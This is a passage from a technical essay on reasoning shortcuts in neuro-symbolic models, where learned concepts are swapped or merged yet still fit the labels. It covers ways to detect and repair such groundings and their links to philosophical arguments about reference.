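Suppose there is a pedestrian and no red light. Both the swapped and the merged model predict the concept values (0, 1), and the car stops. A supervisor sees that there is no red light and sets that concept to 0. This correction changes the values to (0, 0), so the car drives on and causes an accident. Setting "pedestrian" to 1 first would have avoided this, because the values would have gone from (0, 1) to (1, 1) and then to (1, 0), and the car stops in all three cases.

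The same happens with digits. A model that reads the images of a 0 and a 1 as 1 and 0 gets the correct sum, 1. If a user corrects only the first digit, the sum becomes 0 + 0 = 0. Correcting an ordinary, isolated mistake makes all the concepts and the label correct. But under a shortcut, several concepts are often wrong in ways that offset each other, so correcting only one can make the label wrong.

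Models that learn their own inference layer can also fail when a user enters a concept value by hand. Suppose the extractor reports every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1. If a user sees a 3 and types "3", the inference layer gets a value it never received from the extractor during training. Unless the layer was trained separately on such values, its answer could be anything.

### New combinations under the same rule

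A wrong grounding can also fail when the rule stays the same and the inputs change. In the biased parity experiment of Bortolotti and colleagues, the model's label F1 fell from 0.99 on familiar kinds of digit pairs to 0.01 on the kind missing from training, an even digit followed by an odd one. Random answers would have scored far higher, so the model must have been systematically wrong.

A model that subtracts the parities would make exactly this kind of error, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose the inference layer adds one score for the first digit and one for the second, and answers "odd" when the total z is positive. The four totals are then linked:

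z(even, odd) = z(even, even) + z(odd, odd) − z(odd, even).

Training makes the first two terms on the right negative, because those pairs have an even sum. It makes z(odd, even) positive, and subtracting that term lowers the total further. So z(even, odd) is negative, and the model answers "even" with more confidence than for any pair it was trained on. A simple example is a model that subtracts the second parity from the first.

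Such an additive layer would get every new pair wrong whether the extractor reports parities or the true digits. The tested model presumably had a more flexible layer, because an additive one can't compute parity for all four kinds of pairs, and the model reached 0.97 on the missing kind with supervision for both the concepts and the rule. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute many wrong inference layers to simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn a simpler function than the intended one when both fit the data.

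With concept supervision alone, the score on the missing pairs was 0.40. The extractor learns to read the digits, but the training labels don't determine what a flexible inference layer does with any of the 25 combinations of an even digit followed by an odd one.

The same merged concepts would be harmless here if the rule were fixed. If the extractor outputs only each digit's parity and a programmer has written the parity rule by hand, an even digit followed by an odd one produces (0, 1), and the rule correctly returns "odd". Supervising a learned rule during training, without concept supervision, did not make the merged concepts harmless.

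### New combinations that hide the error

Not every new combination exposes a wrong grounding. The model that learned the wrong reading from the sums 0 + 1, 0 + 2 and 1 + 3 reads 0 and 3 as one too high, and 1 and 2 as one too low. These errors cancel when a sum combines a digit from each pair. The model therefore also gets 2 + 3 right, though it has never seen that sum, because it reads the digits as 1 and 4. Of the ten possible sums of two digits from 0 to 3, ignoring order, it gets four right and six wrong.

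The reading of MNIST-EvenOdd that shifts every digit by five behaves similarly. Of the 100 ordered pairs of digits, 50 combine a digit below 5 with a larger one, as the training pairs do, and keep their correct sum. On the other 50, such as 0 + 1, which becomes 5 + 6, the sum is off by ten. A test set with new pairs could fail to expose the error if it combined small digits only with large ones. A digit added to itself always exposes it, since both copies are shifted in the same direction.

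This reading is a relabeling that preserves the training sums, but it is not a symmetry of addition on all pairs.

### Whether a symmetry carries over

A full symmetry of the rule guarantees correct labels on new inputs only if the extractor applies that symmetry to them. If σ is the symmetry and α(g) = σ(g) on a new combination g, then β*(α(g)) = β*(σ(g)) = β*(g), so the label is correct. But α(g) = σ(g) is an assumption about the network, and the rule doesn't guarantee it.

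Suppose a model trained on XOR has seen only 00, 01 and 10, and it flips both bits. If one shared extractor processes each bit separately, it flips a bit the same way whatever the other bit is. It therefore maps the new combination 11 to 00, which still gives the correct label, 0. A network that processes both bits together could flip both bits on the three training combinations but map 11 to 01, which gives the wrong label.

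A label can also stay correct when the extractor applies different symmetries to different inputs. Suppose a car swaps pedestrians and red lights by day but reports both correctly at night. Its ordinary driving is correct at any hour, because neither the swap nor the identity changes the action. Now suppose an engineer discovers the swap in daytime photographs and exchanges the two names. The ambulance is then safe by day. At night, however, the extractor correctly reports a lone pedestrian as (1, 0), the exchange turns this into (0, 1), and in an emergency the ambulance drives on. To repair a relabeling with a single change of names, an engineer needs to know that the extractor applies the same relabeling everywhere the vehicle will drive.

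### Training on a second rule in advance

Developers can exclude a wrong grounding during training by including a rule that would otherwise expose it later. Marconato and colleagues prove that, for deterministic groundings, training on several rules at once is equivalent to training on them joined by "and". Only groundings that give the correct label under every rule remain optimal. The proof assumes that all the tasks share the same true concepts, with the same distribution.

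They tested this on three pairs: 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. The table gives each system's concept F1 and the number of readings that fit the labels.

| Labels | Readings that fit | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Product | 20 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Both | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The count of 20 assumes that the extractor can report any of the ten digits. The paper gives eight, which allows only four possible values for the digit 2. Either way, the product leaves more readings than the sum and still led to better concepts, so the number of remaining shortcuts poorly predicts how wrong the concepts will be. Under the products, the model must read 0 correctly and must read 1 and 3 either correctly or swapped, but it can read 2 as anything. The models with the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks never read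 a 2 correctly, which fits their scores of about three quarters.

With both labels, only the correct reading fits. The sum and product of two numbers determine them up to order, so the model must read each pair as the right two digits, possibly swapped. Since 0 occurs with both 1 and 2, its reading must belong to both pairs, and only 0 does. This determines the readings of 1 and 2, and the reading of 1 then determines that of 3.

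In the survey's example with the pairs 4 and 5, and 3 and 2, the sum and product still left four readings because the two pairs have no digit in common. More generally, if one shared extractor reads the digits, the sum and product determine every digit that is paired with itself or belongs to a pair that shares a digit with a different pair. Each of the eight pairs in MNIST-EvenOdd shares a digit with at least one other, so adding products to the labels would remove all 35 shortcuts without any new images.

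A much weaker rule is sometimes enough. In the survey's example, comparing the two digits as well as adding them still left 15 readings. If the training pairs were 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3, the same comparison would leave only the correct reading. The only wrong reading that fits these sums swaps 0 and 1, so it gets their comparison wrong. A developer therefore can't judge a second rule without looking at the training data and the readings that the first rule allows.

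Suppose every training image for the car has two labels, one for ordinary driving and one for an emergency. Of the 27 groundings that fit the ordinary labels, only four also fit the emergency labels. All four detect a red light when there is no pedestrian, and they always detect a pedestrian. They differ only in whether they report a red light when there is also a pedestrian, which doesn't affect the action in ordinary driving or in an emergency.

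This works only if both labels apply to the same images. If the emergency labels came from separate ambulance recordings, a flexible network might recognise those recordings, for example by a reflection of the blue lights, and use a different grounding for them. Each rule would then constrain the grounding only on its own images.

Obtaining the second label also takes work, and Marconato and colleagues note that designing or collecting a set of related tasks may be impractical. In the ambulance case, the emergency label is "stop" exactly when there is a pedestrian, so collecting it takes the same work as annotating the pedestrian concept directly. The product of two digits is much easier to obtain if the digits' true values are on file, but then the developer could have trained on the digits themselves.

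## Telling a relabeling from a merger, and repairing it

A few annotated images can often show whether a trained model has relabeled its concepts, which only requires renaming them, or merged them, which requires more training.

### The confusion matrix

Suppose an engineer annotates 100 test images for the car, 25 for each combination of pedestrian and red light. A concept confusion matrix has a row for each true combination and a column for each reported one, and each cell counts the images with that pair. The swapped model gives this matrix, again in the order (pedestrian, red light):

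| True \ reported | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

The merged model gives this one:

| True \ reported | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 25 | 0 | 0 |

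In the first matrix, every row and every column has exactly one nonzero cell, so the model has relabeled the combinations. In the second, three rows share the column (0, 1), so the model has merged those three combinations. Real extractors also make scattered mistakes, so the engineer looks for cells with large values. Several such cells in one row mean the model predicts different combinations for the same true combination on different images, for instance by day and at night.

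### Matching

Matching pairs each reported concept with exactly one true concept, choosing the renaming that maximizes total agreement with the annotations. Bortolotti and colleagues measure agreement by correlation, which is 1 if two quantities always rise and fall together and 0 if they have no linear relation.

In the swapped model, the "red light" output has a correlation of 1 with true pedestrians and 0 with true red lights, and the reverse holds for the "pedestrian" output. Keeping the names gives a total correlation of 0 and exchanging them gives 2, so matching exchanges them, which makes all concept values correct.

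In the merged model, the "red light" output correlates equally (0.58) with pedestrians and with red lights. The "pedestrian" output never changes, so it correlates with nothing. Both ways of pairing the outputs with the concepts are equally good, and under either one only 62.5% of the concept values are correct.

The number of possible pairings grows from two for two concepts to about 3.6 million for ten digits. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying them all, in time that grows with the cube of the number of items. A negated yes/no output has a correlation of −1 with the intended concept, so matching can pair the two only if it ignores the sign or treats "yes" and "no" as separate values.

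The engineer should choose the pairing on some annotated images and compute the score on others. Suppose a model guesses digits at random, and the engineer uses the same ten images, one of each digit, for both steps. On average the model reports about 6.5 different symbols, and the matching can pair each one with the digit in an image where the model reported it. The score would be about 65%, although the model's real accuracy is 10%.

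### The collapse score

The collapse score measures how many of the available values the model uses:

Cls = 1 − p/m,

where m is the number of values in the confusion matrix and p is the number that the model reports at least once. The swapped car uses all four combinations, so its score is 1 − 4/4 = 0. The merged car uses two, so its score is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5.

| Model | Correct concept values | Correct after matching | Cls |
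|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Swapped | 50% | 100% | 0 |
| Merged | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0.5 |

Raw accuracy is higher for the merged model than for the swapped one, although only the swapped one is easy to repair. The collapse score does not detect the swap. It is 0 for both the intended and the swapped car, even though the swapped car drives at a lone pedestrian in an emergency.

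The collapse score can also miss mergers, because it counts a value as used even if the value is reported only once. If the merged car mistakenly reported (1, 0) for one of the 100 images and (1, 1) for another, its score would drop from 0.5 to 0. In tests by Bortolotti and colleagues, a self-explaining network trained on digit parity had a collapse score of 0.01, but its concept F1 was only 0.49 after matching.

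The choice of m matters too. The paper's appendix defines m both as the number of different combinations among the true and reported ones and as 2^k for k yes/no concepts. Both definitions give 4 for the car. The 21 concepts of BDD-OIA allow about two million combinations, but its test set has only about 4,500 images, so under the second definition even a perfect model would score above 0.99. The paper reports 0.06 for a concept bottleneck model on BDD-OIA, so it must have used a smaller m. Under the first definition, varied mistakes can lower the score. For example, a model that reported 4,000 combinations, none among the 250 that truly occurred, would score 1 − 4,000/4,250 = 0.06.

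### How many anchor labels are enough

An anchor label is a concept annotation on one example. If the model can only have relabeled its concepts, a few anchors may be enough to determine which relabeling it learned. An anchor cannot distinguish two relabelings that map its true value to the same reported value. So when the possible relabelings form a group, the anchors are sufficient exactly when the identity is the only member that maps every anchor's true value to itself.

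With XOR and a shared extractor, the only alternative to the identity flips every bit. One annotated bit is enough to rule out the flip, since it changes both 0 and 1.

A model trained to tell whether two images show the same digit needs nine anchors, because any permutation of the ten digits fits its labels. After eight anchors, the last two digits could still be swapped, but the ninth leaves only one name for the tenth digit. An engineer who annotates random images instead of picking the digits needs about 19 images on average to cover nine different digits.

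An unrestricted extractor trained on XOR can learn four relabelings, including the identity. Swapping the two bits leaves 00 and 11 unchanged, flipping both bits and swapping them leaves 01 and 10 unchanged, and flipping alone changes all four pairs. One annotated pair therefore always leaves two relabelings possible. Two annotated pairs are enough if one has equal bits and the other has different bits, such as 00 and 01. The pairs 00 and 11 are not enough, because swapping changes neither.

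All these counts assume that the model applies the same relabeling to every image. They can also fail if the model may have merged concepts. Suppose the engineer annotates one image of a lone red light. The swapped car reports it wrongly, so this anchor rules out the swap. But the merged car reports it correctly, so the anchor doesn't reveal that the model gives the same report for pedestrians. The table compares the number of well-chosen anchors needed with and without mergers.

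| Training labels and extractor | Only relabelings possible | Everything that fits the labels |
|---|---|---|
| XOR, shared extractor | 1 | 1 |
| XOR, unrestricted extractor | 2 | 4 |
| Same digit or not, shared extractor | 9 | 9 |
| Parity of a sum, shared extractor | 8 | 10 |
| Two-concept traffic rule, unrestricted extractor | 2 | 3 |
| Sums in MNIST-EvenOdd, shared extractor | 1 | 2 |

The count stays the same in the first and third rows because the training labels already exclude mergers there. In the parity task, eight anchors are enough for a one-to-one relabeling, because only one name is left for the last even digit and one for the last odd digit. If mergers are possible, the model could map those two digits to any digit of the right parity, so they need anchors too.

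MNIST-EvenOdd needs few anchors even with mergers, because its eight sums link the digits in two chains. The even digits form the chain 0, 6, 4, 8, 2 and the odd digits form 5, 1, 9, 3, 7, with each neighbouring pair appearing in one training sum. Once one digit in a chain is known, the sums determine the other four. Each chain has six possible readings, so there are 6 × 6 = 36 combined readings, of which one is correct and 35 are shortcuts. Anchoring one even digit and one odd digit leaves only the correct reading.

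### Training with one labelled image per concept

An anchor can reveal a merger after training, but restoring the lost distinction requires training on the annotated images.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, do this with prototypes. A network turns each image into a vector, and the prototype of a concept is the average vector of its labelled examples. The closer a new image is to a prototype, the higher the probability of that concept. Training uses both the task labels and the labelled examples. When a task label is compatible with several concepts, how much each concept affects the update depends partly on how close the image already is to its prototype, so training tends to favour concepts whose labelled examples resemble the image.

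With prototypes and one labelled image per concept value, DeepProbLog's concept F1 rose from 0.04 to 0.96 on MNIST-EvenOdd and from 0.25 to 0.94 on a Kandinsky task with shapes and colours. Andolfi and Giunchiglia also pretrained an ordinary network on the same labelled images plus more than 150 altered copies, and it reached 0.55 on the digits and 0.91 on the shapes and colours. The prototypes thus made a large difference for the digits, but most of the improvement on the Kandinsky task came from the labelled images.

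In their theory, one labelled image per value can exclude as many shortcuts as labelling every image. This result assumes that the images of each value form a separate cluster and that different values have different nearest prototypes, which rules out mergers from the start. If that assumption held exactly, the last of three shapes or colours would need no label, because only one name would be left for it. But in the experiment, leaving one value unlabelled lowered DeepProbLog's F1 from 0.94 to 0.65, and leaving out two lowered it to 0.42.

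Real dashcam images were much harder. With 126 images annotated for all 21 BDD-OIA concepts, F1 rose only from 0.08 to 0.16, a difference within the variation between runs. The collapse score fell from 0.82 to 0.35, so the model used more combinations of concepts, but it still got most concepts wrong.

Another of their experiments shows that a model may still learn the wrong concepts when it has, in theory, enough anchors. They labelled every 4 and every 9 in MNIST-EvenOdd, one digit from each chain. If an extractor reads each digit separately, only the correct reading fits both these labels and the sums. Yet DeepProbLog's concept F1 was 0.01. If the tested model did read the digits separately, training must have failed to find that reading. Adding a term that rewards the model for using all concept values raised the score to 0.96, which also suggests that optimisation was the problem.

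*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, from September 2026, also uses one labelled image per concept but replaces the rule-specific training loss with a list of candidate answers. For a sum of 10, the candidates are (1, 9), (2, 8) and so on. The method weights each candidate by how well its digits match the prototypes and trains the network towards the weighted average. On MNIST-EvenOdd, it read 96% of digits correctly. Prototypes with a conventional loss reached 85%, and an earlier method that searched the candidates without labelled images reached 27%.

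The paper also removed one component at a time on Visual Sudoku. Using only one candidate per board instead of several lowered digit accuracy from 99% to 73% and board accuracy from 90% to 51%. Removing the prototype anchors lowered them less, to 90% and 60%, though the paper concludes that losing the anchors did the most damage. The 90% digit accuracy without anchors is surprisingly high, because board labels alone can't determine which digit is called 1. Presumably the labelled images still entered the training in some other way.

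### Renaming with guarantees

If a model has kept every concept separate, annotations are needed only to name them. *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane, 2025) studies this case for numerical concepts such as an object's position. It assumes that each output of a trained network already corresponds to one concept, though the outputs may be out of order and on a different, possibly nonlinear, scale.

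For each concept, they fit a regression that predicts the annotated values from all the outputs. A penalty called the group lasso pushes the weights of unneeded outputs towards zero, and the output with the largest remaining weights is the likely match. If two concepts have the same best output, a matching step finds the best one-to-one assignment. The number of annotated examples that guarantees the right pairing grows in proportion to

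p + √(8p · log(d/δ)) + 8 · log(d/δ),

where d is the number of concepts, δ the accepted probability of failure and p the number of features that the regression computes from each output. With p = 1 and δ = 0.05, going from 10 concepts to 1,000 requires only about 1.8 times as many examples. Noisier annotations require more. The guarantee also requires the outputs to be almost uncorrelated with each other, although the method often worked in experiments where they were not.

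Pairing accuracy depended heavily on how well the network had separated the concepts. On simulated data with ten concepts, the linear version paired 97% of them correctly from 10 annotated examples when it used outputs from a network called DMS-VAE. With another network, iVAE, it paired 44% correctly from 10 examples and 80% from 100, and it needed 10,000 to pair practically all of them correctly. Even then, the renamed outputs explained only 28% of the variation in the true concepts, compared with 77% for DMS-VAE, so a correct pairing doesn't guarantee good concepts. The method also returns a pairing for a merged model, so the engineer has to check how well the outputs predict the annotations too.

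Marconato and colleagues suggest preventing mergers during training and renaming the concepts afterwards. One way to prevent mergers is to make the model reconstruct each image from its concepts, which is difficult if it assigns the same concept to a 3 and a 5. A pure relabeling doesn't hinder reconstruction, so correcting the names still requires annotations. In Andolfi and Giunchiglia's tests on MNIST-EvenOdd, however, reconstruction alone left the collapse score at 0.70 for all three systems.

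### Disagreement between separately trained models

Without concept annotations, an engineer can still train several models on the same labels and compare their concepts. If models that fit the labels perfectly disagree on a concept, the labels don't determine it. Agreement is weaker evidence that the labels do determine it, because all the models may have learned the same shortcut.

Suppose one car has the intended grounding and another has the swapped one. For a lone pedestrian, one car predicts (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), so their average gives each a probability of one half. For an empty street, both predict (0, 0), so the average gives it a probability of one. The entropy of the average, which measures how widely its probability is spread, is high only where the two cars disagree.

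The engineer can also compare two models on unlabelled images by building a confusion matrix with one model's reports as rows and the other's as columns. The intended and swapped cars give a one-to-one pattern. If the second car has the merged grounding, three rows share a column. This means either that the second model has merged concepts or that the first separates images by something other than a concept, such as the weather. Two models with the same merger would also give a one-to-one pattern, so the matrix would not reveal it.

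Independent training runs may all learn the same easy shortcut. Marconato and colleagues describe BEARS, an ensemble method that counters this by training extractors with an extra term that rewards differences between them, then averaging their outputs. They report that 5 to 10 extractors are enough in practice. NeSyDM instead uses a single diffusion model. It starts with all concepts hidden and fills them in over several steps, so later values can depend on earlier ones.

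For XOR, a model can split its probability evenly between (1, 0) and (0, 1) only if the second bit depends on the first. A model that predicts each bit independently can fit every label only by putting all its probability on one reading.

### Spreading belief evenly over an orbit

If the rule's symmetries are known, the averaging method of Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf produces this even split from a single model. The method averages the original network's probabilities for whole pairs, so that network can still predict the bits independently. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf argue for an even split because it is the only distribution over an orbit that the symmetries leave unchanged.

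They tested this on pairs of digit images, with each digit's parity as a concept and the XOR of the two parities as the label. Of 20 trained models, 11 flipped the parities, and the models' average confidence was 98%. The calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.54. Averaging each model's parity probabilities with their flipped version reduced the error to 0.01.

The calibration of ordinary ensembles depended on how their models happened to split between the two readings. One group of ten split evenly and had a calibration error of 0.005, while the other had 0.589. Combining all 20 models still gave 0.532. Eleven of them were flipped, so the ensemble got nearly every parity wrong, with about 55% confidence. NeSyDM did better, at 0.06, but it never learned XOR in 2 of 20 runs.

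A useless model can also have a low calibration error. When Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf trained a network with independent bit predictions directly towards the even split, it gave every bit a probability of one half on every image. Its calibration error was 0.016, about as low as with averaging, but it predicted only 50% of the labels correctly.

Label accuracy also helps detect a wrong choice of symmetries. In another task, the labels distinguished three groups of digits, {0}, {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5}. When the averaging wrongly treated 0 as interchangeable with 1 and 2, label accuracy fell from 99.6% to 83.5%, while the calibration error on the ambiguous digits stayed below 0.01.

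Averaging shows the uncertainty but doesn't repair the grounding. After averaging, a model that swaps 1 and 2 and a model that labels both as 1 each assign probability one half to each digit. Renaming can repair only the first model, so the engineer should keep the original outputs to tell them apart.

The uncertainty is still useful for choosing which images to annotate, as Marconato and colleagues recommend. For the car with the swapped grounding, averaging over the swap makes the report uncertain when the image shows only a pedestrian or only a red light. The report for an empty street stays certain, so annotating that image would add nothing. Annotating one of the uncertain images and comparing the annotation with the model's original output shows that the names need to be exchanged. If the model swaps them everywhere, that one annotation is enough to correct every report.

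## Why the intended meaning must come from outside the training problem

One annotated image can be enough to correct the names in the swapped car, but the annotator has to know what the image shows and what the names should mean. When the rule treats two symbols alike, more training on the same images, labels and rule can't replace that knowledge.

### Two engineers with the same file

Suppose two engineers give a learning program the same file, which contains dashcam images, their labels, and the rule "stop if and only if A or B". The first engineer means "pedestrian" by A and "red light" by B, and the second means the reverse. The rule is correct under both readings. If the program returns the same extractor to both engineers, at least one of them gets the wrong grounding.

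The general argument has four steps.

1. Let T be the training problem, and let σT be the same problem with A and B exchanged in the rule.
2. "A or B" is true exactly when "B or A" is true, so σT = T.
3. Let M be a learning method that ignores the spelling and order of the symbols. Exchanging the symbols in the problem then only exchanges the two outputs of the learned extractor, so M(σT) = σM(T).
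4. Since σT = T, it follows that M(T) = σM(T).

If M is deterministic, swapping the two outputs of its extractor changes nothing, so the outputs must agree on every image. Such an extractor can fit the labels, for example by turning on both outputs whenever the car should stop, but its outputs don't distinguish a pedestrian from a red light. If M is randomized, it is as likely to return the swapped grounding as the intended one, so it returns the intended one at most half the time.

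Neural network training normally involves chance, because the initial weights of all outputs are drawn at random from the same distribution. The argument also applies to swapping two values, such as 0 and 1 in XOR. In Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf's parity experiment, 11 of 20 models learned the swapped values, close to the half expected by chance.

A programmer could break the tie with a convention, such as always assigning A to the feature that appears in more images. In BDD-OIA, where red lights are far more common than people, this would suit the second engineer but not the first. Any other convention that uses only the file has the same problem.

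Marconato and colleagues describe a similar case in reinforcement learning. An agent has to reach a pickaxe and a gem before it reaches a door, while avoiding lava. The pickaxe and the gem play the same role in this task, so the agent can swap their symbols and still earn the full reward. The swap doesn't slow down learning, but it can do harm when the agent reuses the symbols in other tasks.

### Which concepts count as true

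The definition of a shortcut relies on the true concepts g, but these are not in the engineers' file either. Xu makes this explicit by listing the intended mapping separately from the constraints in the definition. This mapping is what the analyst has decided the symbols should mean.

The analyst also chooses the vocabulary. Bortolotti and colleagues note that several vocabularies, at different levels of abstraction, may be valid for one task, and that the choice can change the results about shortcuts. Suppose the driving task had only one concept, "reason to stop". The merged car's "red light" output is on exactly when there is a reason to stop, so by this standard the car has learned the concept perfectly and only the output's name is wrong.

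The number of shortcuts also depends on the analyst's choice of concepts, even when the images and labels stay the same. There are none with the single concept and 26 with "pedestrian" and "red light". If the analyst divides pedestrians into adults and children, there are 823,542, as many as when the rule also covers stop signs.

Some vocabularies don't fit the theory's assumptions. If "red light" were the only concept, we couldn't explain why the car stops for pedestrians at a green light. A concept like "this pedestrian is about to cross" may be impossible to read from a single photograph. But usually more than one vocabulary fits. Marconato and colleagues describe the case where the model's vocabulary differs from the true one as open and so far unexplored.

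### Rules that leave no choice

The symbol-exchange argument applies only to rules with a symmetry. Marconato and colleagues give a rule without one, y = 2C₁ + C₂, where C₁ and C₂ are yes/no concepts. The four combinations have the labels 0, 1, 2 and 3, so if all of them occur in training, a model that predicts every label correctly must also identify both concepts correctly. Exchanging the symbols gives a different rule, y = 2C₂ + C₁, so the two engineers would no longer send the same file.

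In this case the labels supply the intended meaning. Someone who knows what C₁ and C₂ stand for has to assign the labels, and each label states the values of both concepts, so labelling an image takes as much work as annotating its concepts. When the task is to add two digits, each sum gives less information than annotating both digits would. But if both digits share an extractor and the data include all digit pairs, the sums together still determine every digit.

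Even when the training problem determines the grounding, it does so only relative to the chosen vocabulary and only on inputs like those in the training set. Suppose every pedestrian in the training photographs is on a zebra crossing. An output that detects people on zebra crossings then agrees with the intended "pedestrian" on every training image, but it misses someone who crosses elsewhere. Nobody can tell from the training problem which of the two the engineer meant.

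A rule without symmetries can still allow groundings that merge distinct concepts, so it doesn't guarantee the intended grounding by itself. The rule and the data together must exclude every other grounding.

### Suggestive names

The computer scientist Drew McDermott warned against relying on names in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). Programmers were calling parts of their programs "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL", which suggested abilities the programs might not have. McDermott called these names "wishful mnemonics" and wrote that a researcher who used them was "merely begging the question". He recommended a neutral name like "G0034", so that researchers would have to show that the code did some part of what they claimed. The blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces the passage.

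If we replace the names in the traffic rule with arbitrary symbols, it becomes "stop if and only if G0034 or G0035". A standard neuro-symbolic program trains the same way on this version because it never uses the spelling of the names. The only change is that a human reader no longer gets the impression that the program already has the concept of a pedestrian.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the symbol grounding problem in 1990. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) recounts his example of trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Every definition leads to more symbols, never to the things they stand for. Harnad asked how symbols could have meaning that was not "parasitic on the meanings in our heads", as quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024).

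Harnad's answer was to connect symbols to two kinds of non-symbolic representation: copies of how things appear to the senses, and detectors for the features that members of a category share. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), which he co-wrote, adds that people don't need to ground every word this way. If they can pick out what enough words refer to, they can learn the rest from definitions.

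A neuro-symbolic model has much of what Harnad asked for, since its neural network connects each symbol to features of images. The swapped car's "red light" output reliably detects pedestrians, so the symbol is connected to something in the world, but not to what the engineer meant. Harnad wanted a system's meanings not to depend on the people who interpret them, but engineers who reuse a concept by name need the model's meaning to match their own.

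### Structure without reference

The mathematician Max Newman raised a related problem in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928). Bertrand Russell had argued that we can know only the structure of the parts of the world that we don't perceive. Newman explained structure using a group of people and a map of who knows whom. The map has a dot for each person and a line between every two people who know each other, so it has the same structure as the group, although dots are nothing like people.

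Newman objected that we learn almost nothing from being told only that some relation with a given structure exists. Suppose four people form a ring in which each knows only the two next to them. Any four spoons have a relation with the same structure, because we can number them and link 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, and 4 to 1. Given enough objects, we can define a relation with any structure. According to *Is Structure Not Enough*, Russell's view therefore leaves only the number of objects to discover by observation.

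The traffic rule has a similar weakness if nobody specifies what its symbols mean. It then requires only that there be two properties of images such that the label is "stop" exactly when an image has at least one of them. Any collection of images meets this requirement, however the images are labeled, because we can let the first property be "has the label 'stop'" and the second be one that no image has. With ten "stop" images there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 suitable pairs of properties, since each of these images can have the first, the second or both.

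The philosopher Hilary Putnam extended this kind of argument to language. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), he reinterpreted the sentence "A cat is on a mat" so that "cat" sometimes refers to cherries and "mat" to trees, while the sentence stays true in exactly the same circumstances. The basic method is to swap objects. If every name refers to the object that replaces its old one, and every predicate changes to match, every sentence keeps its truth value. Putnam concluded that the truth of our sentences can't determine what our words refer to.

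Putnam's exchange works for any language because it changes the meaning of every word at once. A training problem is more constrained because each label stays attached to its image. If we exchange the meanings of "pedestrian" and "red light", the rule must still give each image the same label. Only some relabelings meet this condition, and a rule like y = 2C₁ + C₂ allows none.

### Causes and natural properties

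A common reply to Putnam is that a word refers to whatever stands in the right causal relation to our use of it. "Cat" refers to cats and not to cherries because cats cause us to say "cat". For the driving model, an engineer could get the corresponding evidence by removing the pedestrian from a photograph, leaving everything else unchanged, and seeing which output changes.

In the swapped car, the "red light" output would change. On a simple causal theory, that output therefore means "pedestrian", which accurately describes what it detects. Causal contact can thus give an output a meaning other than the intended one. The engineer can recognize the error from the experiment only because they know what was in the photograph and what "red light" should mean.

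Putnam answered that a causal theory of reference is just more theory, and its words need interpreting too. Newman had already made a similar point about Russell, who used the term "causal continuity" for the relation that structures the world. The term just names whatever relation has that structure, unless we know something about the relation besides its structure. *A Relational Response to Newman's Objection to Russell's Causal Theory of Perception* (2013) argues that Newman's objection can be extended to every causal theory of perception.

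The philosopher David Lewis replied in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) that the causal theory requires the causal relation itself to hold, whatever anyone says about it, rather than the addition of a sentence about causes. Similarly, in machine learning, adding the formula "red lights cause red_light" to the rule would only add symbols, while editing photographs and recording which output changes would add data.

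Lewis favoured a different reply, that some properties are more natural than others and words tend to refer to the natural ones. "Red light" is more natural than "red light by day or pedestrian at night". For a learning program, this would mean ranking the possible features. Such a ranking could exclude many contrived groundings and perhaps the merger "pedestrian or red light", but not the swap, because the swapped and intended groundings use the same two properties. Newman had considered a version of this idea that admits only "real" relations, and thought its defenders would have to separate important relations from trivial ones.

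### What the architecture and simplicity can add

Annotations are the most direct source of outside information, and a few anchor labels can identify which relabeling a model has learned. Other sources often depend on someone's earlier annotations or fail to distinguish between some relabelings, even though they seem to take less work.

When an architecture reads each digit from its own image, the programmer has specified which symbol belongs to which image. For dashcam photographs, Marconato and colleagues note that separating the objects requires either bounding boxes, which are rarely available, or an object detector, which can add errors. If the detector already recognises people and traffic lights, much of the intended meaning comes from the annotations used to train it.

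A developer can also change the rule. Marconato and colleagues suggest adding that a red light and a green light can't both be on. A model that confuses pedestrians with red lights would then violate the rule when a pedestrian appears at a green light. This works only if the training data include such scenes and the added rule is true, which it may not be at a junction with several traffic lights. Their overview lists no benchmark on which anyone has tested this strategy. The strategy also can't be used for adding digits, because a different rule would no longer be addition.

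Preferring the simplest solution does not remove the need for outside information. The intended and swapped groundings of the traffic rule are equally simple, because each needs one detector for pedestrians and one for red lights. The merged grounding could even be simpler, since its second output never has to detect anything.

The biased parity task of Bortolotti and colleagues is a clearer example. Subtracting the digits' parities fails on the kind of pair missing from the training data, but they point out that it requires much simpler concepts and a much simpler rule than the intended solution.

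Training is biased toward some solutions over others, and this bias can help. In Xu's experiments with sums and products, the network could have confused the digits without changing the label at twelve label values, besides the product zero, but it made no such error at any of them. A developer can't count on this happening without checking some of the concepts.

### Labels from pretrained models

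Models trained on pictures with text can link the word "pedestrian" to pedestrians, because people have written that word next to photographs of them. This distinguishes the two engineers' cases once they replace A and B with real names. The outside information then comes from the many people who wrote the text.

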